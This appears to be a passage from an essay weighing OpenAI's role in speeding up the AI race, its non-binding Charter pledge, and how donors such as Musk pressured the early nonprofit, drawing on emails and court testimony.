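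He was largely right about the models themselves, since other developers were close behind OpenAI. The defence is weaker for ChatGPT and the boom in investment that followed, which OpenAI may have brought forward by a year or two. The extra time would have been valuable only if people had used it well, for example to develop safety methods or pass laws before the most dangerous systems arrived. Governments had shown little urgency before ChatGPT, so some of that time would probably have been wasted.

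Another weakness of the defence is that every new entrant can say the race will go on without it. The founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI could each reasonably treat the race as beyond their control, yet together they gave Google three strong competitors it might not otherwise have had.

OpenAI promised in its Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The attorneys general made the restructured company adopt the Charter as its guiding principles, but the promise is not in its certificate of incorporation, so it isn't legally binding. Keeping it would be very costly for a company with shareholders and thousands of employees paid in stock. A pure nonprofit that was already a year or more behind could have kept it easily, though it would have had much less help to offer.

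### Would donors have interfered less?

The pure nonprofit would also have depended on people with opinions about how to use its influence. In September 2017, Musk was negotiating the terms of a for-profit company and wanted to "unequivocally have initial control". On September 20, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to him that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an AI dictatorship. Musk replied the same day that he would no longer fund OpenAI until the two men made a firm commitment to stay.

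He had no shares in OpenAI at the time and couldn't take back what he had given. His power came from supplying more than half of its income while it had little in reserve. He used that power again the following January, when he called the board "very weak" and warned that his engagement would fall to near zero unless things changed.

Musk also pushed the charity to go faster. In 2016 he told Brockman that OpenAI must hire the best people or "get whipped by Deepmind". Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's chief futurist, testified that when Musk left the board in 2018, Musk told staff he wanted to move faster on his own. Achiam said he told Musk that a race to AGI was unsafe, and Musk called him a "jackass". Achiam has more than $10 million in OpenAI shares and was testifying in its defence, but his account is consistent with the emails. No investor was involved, so the pressure to race came from a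 donor's fear of Google.

Donors' influence differs from investors' in useful ways, because donors earn nothing from an early release and can't vote directors out. Some may also want caution. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 largely because it was worried about the risks of AI. But that grant came with a board seat for Karnofsky, so large gifts could also buy a formal say.

A charity is safer from such pressure if it has many donors or an endowment. OpenAI had made some progress toward this by 2018, when other donors largely replaced Musk's quarterly gifts. But very few people can give $100 million, and a lab that wanted to stay near the frontier would have needed several gifts of that size. The more closely a donation-funded OpenAI tried to keep up with Google, the more it would have depended on a handful of billionaires.
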